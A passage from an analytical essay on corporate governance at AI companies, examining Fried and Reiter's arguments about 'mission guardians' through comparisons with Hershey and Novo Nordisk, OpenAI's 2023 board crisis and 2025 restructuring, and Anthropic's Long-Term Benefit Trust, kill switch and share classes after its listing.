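Several well-known companies also answer to a trust or foundation rather than to ordinary shareholders. Fried and Reiter leave them out because guardians can override investors for the sake of a mission only if the company has investors and the mission conflicts with their interests.

| Company | Who controls it | Outside investors? | Why Fried and Reiter exclude it |
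|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | A charitable trust that supports a school | Yes | The trust needs Hershey's profits |
| Novo Nordisk | A Danish foundation | Yes | The foundation's research and charity depend on Novo's profits |
| Bosch | An industrial trust with 93% of the votes | No; a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the equity | There are no investors to override |
| Patagonia | A trust with all the voting shares | No; a nonprofit holds the other shares | There are no investors to override |

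Hershey's structure is the closest match to OpenAI's. Its trustees choose their own successors and hold about 80% of the company's votes, enough to decide who sits on its board. But their duty is to keep funding the school, and they would breach it by choosing directors who sacrificed profit to other aims. Hershey's directors must also put stockholders first. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the trustees may still steer the company toward their own preferences, but they expect such conflicts to be minor.

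Novo Nordisk is a harder case. Its foundation exists partly to give the company a stable basis and partly to support medical research, diabetes care in Denmark, and "scientific, humanitarian and social purposes". Fried and Reiter assume the foundation will serve those purposes by spending its income from the company. It could conceivably also serve them by pressing Novo Nordisk to sell insulin more cheaply, and then its interests would differ from those of other shareholders.

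These exclusions are reasonable because they depend on each organisation's purpose, not its performance. Hershey and Novo Nordisk even slightly support the argument. They suggest that self-appointed controllers and outside investors can coexist when both want the company to make money, and that the trouble at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI therefore came from conflicting aims. But the exclusions leave only two cases of fully insulated guardians.

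### How well double trouble describes OpenAI

Two cases are enough to show that guardians can do too much, but they are little evidence of how often it happens. Ben & Jerry's guardians lasted 21 years before their public breakdown, and OpenAI's lasted about four after investors arrived. Two breakdowns in a combined 25 years seems high, but Fried and Reiter don't compare it with how often ordinary boards have ruinous fights with founders or large shareholders.

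OpenAI's investors also came through the crisis with their stakes intact, and the planned share sale went ahead within three months. Fried and Reiter often write, accurately, that guardians "endangered or harmed" investors, but their definition of double trouble requires harm. A near miss matters to investors because they should pay less for shares in a company whose board might destroy it. Fried and Reiter also suggest that investors may have suffered when Murati and Sutskever left to become competitors, but that is a different kind of injury from Unilever's years of litigation.

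The dispute over the board's reasons is a bigger problem. Fried and Reiter answer that double trouble followed "regardless of actual motives". This conflicts with their own definition, which depends on how the guardians saw their mission. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors had said publicly what they wanted, so anyone can check whether they got it. If OpenAI's directors mainly wanted a chief executive they could trust and supervise, they certainly failed, and most of them lost their seats in the attempt. But in that case, the number of safety researchers who later left is a poor measure of how badly the firing backfired.

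Even if safety was the motive, the crisis should be compared with what would have happened if the board had left Altman alone. He would still have been running OpenAI, and the directors would still have doubted what he told them. Some researchers unhappy with the pace of work might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter write that the crisis "may well have caused, or at least accelerated" the departures of Murati and Sutskever, but accelerating them would be a much smaller effect than causing them. It would help to know whether safety staff left OpenAI faster than they left rival labs, and whether OpenAI tested its models less thoroughly after the crisis, but Fried and Reiter make neither comparison.

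The mission also extended beyond OpenAI, so researchers who left could have advanced it elsewhere, or set it back by adding competitors to the race.

Sutskever is an awkward example of a safety-minded researcher whom the firing drove away, because he voted for it himself as a guardian. Fried and Reiter count him twice, as a departing director and as a departing researcher. The evidence that Murati was especially concerned about safety is thin. The paper relies on a Hollywood Reporter article that described her as having long tried to "reform or slow down the company from within". She helped both sides during the crisis, so her part in it doesn't settle the question. For broader evidence, a footnote cites a May 2024 Economist article in which Toner and McCauley noted the departure of "senior safety-focused talent" after Altman came back, but they were defending their own decision to fire him.

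Fried also overstated the board's turnover when he told Gioino that all the board members who cared about safety were gone. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was still on the nonprofit's board when the paper listed its members.

The comparison between the two companies holds up better in another respect, since each board started a fight it could not win. Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's operations and could hand the Israeli business to Zinger, while OpenAI's employees could move to Microsoft. Fried and Reiter suggest in a footnote that Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. OpenAI's directors seem to have misunderstood the limits of their power too. The worry that guardians will do too much is therefore closer to the usual worry that they will do too little than the Forum post implies, because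 the pressure that makes cautious guardians give in can also defeat bold ones.

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians might work well for decades, or even indefinitely, and they doubt that OpenAI's present directors will cause another crisis soon. They also recognise that AI, unlike ice cream, could seriously threaten humanity, and that society might benefit from having guardians inside AI companies. They do not know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are socially desirable. They write that such guardians might do too little or too much, but that one can hope they will be "just right".

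Published responses to the paper have mostly been summaries, and nobody appears to have published a detailed rebuttal. The summaries have dropped some of the paper's caution. For example, Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), written for people who work with boards, reports Fried and Reiter's view that the firing "weakened the safety-focused mission" but leaves out their qualifier "may well".

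## Anthropic's kill switch, OpenAI's 2025 structure and the lessons drawn

Anthropic is the third company in Fried and Reiter's study, and the only one that deliberately gave its stockholders a way to remove the mission guardians. Fried and Reiter call guardians who can be removed this way "partly insulated".

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

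The PBC form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but gives them little reason to do so. As Anthropic pointed out in September 2023, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its products affect them, but the general public can't, and Anthropic expected AI's effects on the public to be unusually large. It therefore wanted some directors to answer to somebody other than investors. It did not expect this to affect everyday business, but wanted to make sure, for example, that managers checked new models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market.

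According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave it to the trustees of a new Long-Term Benefit Trust. The stock has almost no financial value, but it let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then three. Each increase came on a fixed date or when Anthropic had raised a set amount of money. Fried and Reiter write that the last increase was due in May 2027 or when Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic passed that sum well before the date. The board has since grown to seven directors, and the trust elects four of them.

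The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and trustees now elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in Anthropic. They can ask the company for information, although it may withhold some, for instance to protect customers' confidentiality.

Anthropic's trustees must weigh the same three interests as its directors, including stockholders' returns, while OpenAI's guardians serve only the mission. Fried and Reiter expect this to make a clash with investors less likely at Anthropic, because the trustees never have to ignore investors and could always choose to favour them.

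The trustees are also weaker. They get five days' notice of certain major transactions but cannot veto them. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter examined, some board decisions could require the consent of either a director elected by investors or 61% of the directors. The trust's four appointees would make up only 57% of a seven-member board, so they would have needed a fifth vote. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), on the forum LessWrong, found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Anthropic had dropped this rule from its charter, though an unpublished agreement with investors may still give their director some special powers.

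### The kill switch

Morley and colleagues list three ways to change the trust or its powers. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders can also make a change without the trustees' consent.

Fried and Reiter call this last route a kill switch, and Anthropic calls it a failsafe. Stockholders could use it to strip the trust of its powers, and presumably to dismiss the trustees and the directors those trustees had elected.

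Neither Forum post gives the majority required to remove the trust, and a small difference could determine who can block removal. If removal took, hypothetically, 85% of the votes, any holder or group with more than 15% could prevent it. Fried and Reiter estimate that Anthropic's seven co-founders each held slightly less than 2% of the equity in early 2026, or just under 14% together. They would have needed a few allies to protect the trust at a threshold of 85%, but could have done it alone at 90%.

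Trustees who can be dismissed may avoid the decisions the trust exists to make. Fried and Reiter accept this objection, and think the kill switch makes guardians less likely to harm investors but more likely to do too little for the mission. Morley and colleagues reply that the switch protects stockholders and that the required majority rises over time. Anthropic explained that it wanted to be able to correct mistakes early, when it had little experience of the trust, and to make changes harder as the technology became more dangerous.

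Fried and Reiter add that investors would probably leave the trust alone if humanity were really at risk. Even if they wanted to act, they might fear public criticism or government intervention. On this view, the kill switch mainly deters trustees from behaving unreasonably.

That is reassuring only if investors can recognise the danger. The trustees would probably have to act on a disputed forecast about a model that had not yet hurt anyone, while stockholders would lose money immediately. Investors could sincerely but wrongly believe the trustees were being unreasonable. Outsiders also could not easily tell whether quiet trustees saw no danger or were afraid of losing their powers.

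Fried and Reiter suggest that the dispute at Ben & Jerry's can explain why Anthropic wanted a kill switch. The dates fit, since Anthropic adopted the arrangement in June 2023, almost two years after the dispute became public. But Anthropic gave a simpler reason. It said the trust was an experiment and that few people get something like this right the first time.

### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changed

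Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale and a private placement alongside it. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company set out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits? |
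|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
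| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The general vote fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't, so the founders decide those too if they vote together. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

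The listing also seems to have changed who can use the kill switch. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Fried and Reiter had expected a listing to dilute the founders' stakes and make it harder for them to block the switch. Instead the founders received a share whose voting power new stock cannot dilute.

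If Mowshowitz is right, the switch now gives outside investors much less protection, because they would need the founders' help to use it. Anthropic's leaders and staff, whom the trust is supposed to oversee, could now apparently remove its powers by voting, whereas Altman and OpenAI's staff had to threaten a mass departure to get rid of their directors. Anthropic's founders may care more about the mission than other stockholders do, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Even so, trustees will find it hard to restrain a chief executive who can overrule them with the support of his co-founders and staff.

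Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving when Anthropic filed. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was joining the trust, but by October he was no longer on Lichtenberg's list. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. The original group included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, but none of the current four made their career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

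Sources disagree about whom the trust has appointed to the board. In early October loops listed the trust's appointees as Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Liddell's position is less certain because loops worked it out by elimination. The fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. But Fried and Reiter, writing that spring, had counted Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, as a trust appointee and Liddell as a choice of the common stockholders. If the trust gives one of its four seats to a founder, it has only three left for outsiders.

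Amodei now chairs the board. She also sits on its nominating and governance committee, which the trustees must notify before appointing a new trustee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill such a committee. But the trust's majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which exempts it from that rule, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. The trust's control of the board has therefore made it easier for an executive to have a say in who oversees her.

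Amazon and Google could still put pressure on Anthropic without voting shares. Zinner puts their stakes after the sale at 14.6% and 13.4%. Both also supply the company with computing power, and Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion in the coming years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Zinner says suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, though this is not evidence that any supplier has used those rights to press Anthropic. During OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, a supplier without a vote had considerable influence.

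### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI, by contrast, tried to remove its guardians' control altogether. In December 2024 it proposed turning the capped-profit company into a PBC that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would become a minority stockholder and spend its money on causes such as health care and education. Fried and Reiter report that the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap.

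However, OpenAI, Inc. was a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operated, had a say in the plan. OpenAI gave up part of it in May 2025 after talks with them, and on 28 October it completed a version that they did not object to. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring removed the profit caps, and the Foundation gave up its claim to profits above them, which could have been enormous if AGI had proved very profitable. In return, it received 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant for more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. Outsiders can't tell whether the Foundation got a fair price, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the final caps or the full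 terms of the warrant.

The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove any of them. Other stockholders can also remove directors, but only with two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The PBC began with seven directors, so these stockholders could have removed at most two in the first year. Microsoft's 27% was more than a third of the shares outside the Foundation, so if votes were proportional to shares, the other stockholders could not have removed a director without Microsoft's support. The Foundation would have chosen any replacement.

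The attorneys general also wanted safety decisions to stay with the nonprofit. The PBC's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the PBC's board.

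When OpenAI's restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, were also directors of the PBC. The attorneys general required the Foundation to have a second director who is not on the PBC's board within a year, and required directors who serve on both boards to attend annual training on their duties. OpenAI must also report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission, make senior executives available to the attorneys general every quarter, and give 21 days' notice before reducing the Foundation's rights.

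### How much control the Foundation kept

Fried and Reiter think that the risk of double trouble remains. The profit cap had never limited what the guardians could do, so removing it didn't make them more accountable to investors. They also expect little from the PBC's legal duties. Outside safety matters, directors must balance profit, the mission and other people's interests, but Delaware law does not specify how. Directors could give profit a weight of 20% and the other two 40% each.

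A stockholder who objected would have trouble winning in court. A PBC director's decision stands if it was informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Until the company is publicly listed, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At the valuation implied by the Foundation's stake, 2% would be worth $10 billion.

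Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring, takes almost the opposite view. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a former OpenAI employee and three advocates wrote that the outcome still went against the charitable mission but was much better than OpenAI's first proposal. They credited the attorneys general with winning 20 concessions and considered the nonprofit's power over safety decisions the most important change.

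Critics argue that the nonprofit lost too much power. It used to control the whole business and had reserved the right to govern AGI. Its mission now takes priority only on safety and security, which may not cover matters such as lobbying. The scope of the committee's powers depends partly on an unpublished document from September 2024. Its part-time directors would also need their own staff and experts to check the work of a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain also warns that the warrant could reward the Foundation for speed when caution would be better for the public.

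Both judgments depend on how the directors who sit on both boards will behave. Fried and Reiter emphasise that these directors are the guardians and now run the PBC directly, so investors remain exposed. Not For Private Gain warns that they may come to think like company directors, which would make the Foundation's power to hire and fire them almost meaningless.

Fried and Reiter largely share that fear in the short run. OpenAI presumably chose the new directors partly because it expected them to behave differently from the old ones. Strong competitors have reduced the benefit of slowing OpenAI down, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The Foundation also gets a share of the PBC's profits to spend on causes its directors favour. Fried and Reiter's warning about reckless guardians mainly concerns later decades, when different people will hold these seats. Over the next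 few years, the worry that the directors will be too accommodating is better supported, and a strong, well-staffed safety committee would do more to prevent this than another limit on the directors' powers.

### Advice to investors and regulators

Fried and Reiter warn investors that shares in a company with guardians are risky, especially when nobody can remove the guardians. They predict that few companies will deliberately choose fully insulated guardians after what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and recommend a kill switch like Anthropic's to reduce the risk.

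Anthropic's listing complicates this advice. Buyers paid about $81 billion in the public offering alone, even though they can't outvote the founders while the Class F share lasts and probably can't use the kill switch without the founders' help. Investors will evidently accept guardians they can't remove if they expect a company to grow fast enough, so founders who want strong guardians may be able to raise money more easily than Fried and Reiter suppose.

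Fried and Reiter's advice to regulators is more persuasive. They doubt that many AI companies will install guardians voluntarily, and think that guardians at only one or two companies would do society little good, because an unguarded rival would take up any dangerous but profitable project those guardians abandoned. They cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to relax a safety policy. Anthropic had previously paused work on models that it might class as dangerous, but it said it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

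Anthropic has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which a successful, careful company leads others to improve. That could make even one set of guardians worth having. But Mowshowitz understood Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company would not slow AI development alone, because the whole industry would have to take part. Fried and Reiter make a similar point.

Tallarita's 2023 argument about AI companies' need for cash leads to public regulation for a different reason. If he is right, the limits have to come from outside the companies and apply to all of them. But Fried and Reiter caution that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes so quickly. Tallarita wrote in 2024 that state attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits' directors well.

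The conditions imposed on OpenAI partly address that problem. The attorneys general no longer have to discover a breach on their own, because OpenAI must meet them regularly and pay for experts to help them assess any deal that would weaken the Foundation. But their authority over OpenAI comes from its origins as a charity, so it doesn't extend to competitors that began as ordinary companies.
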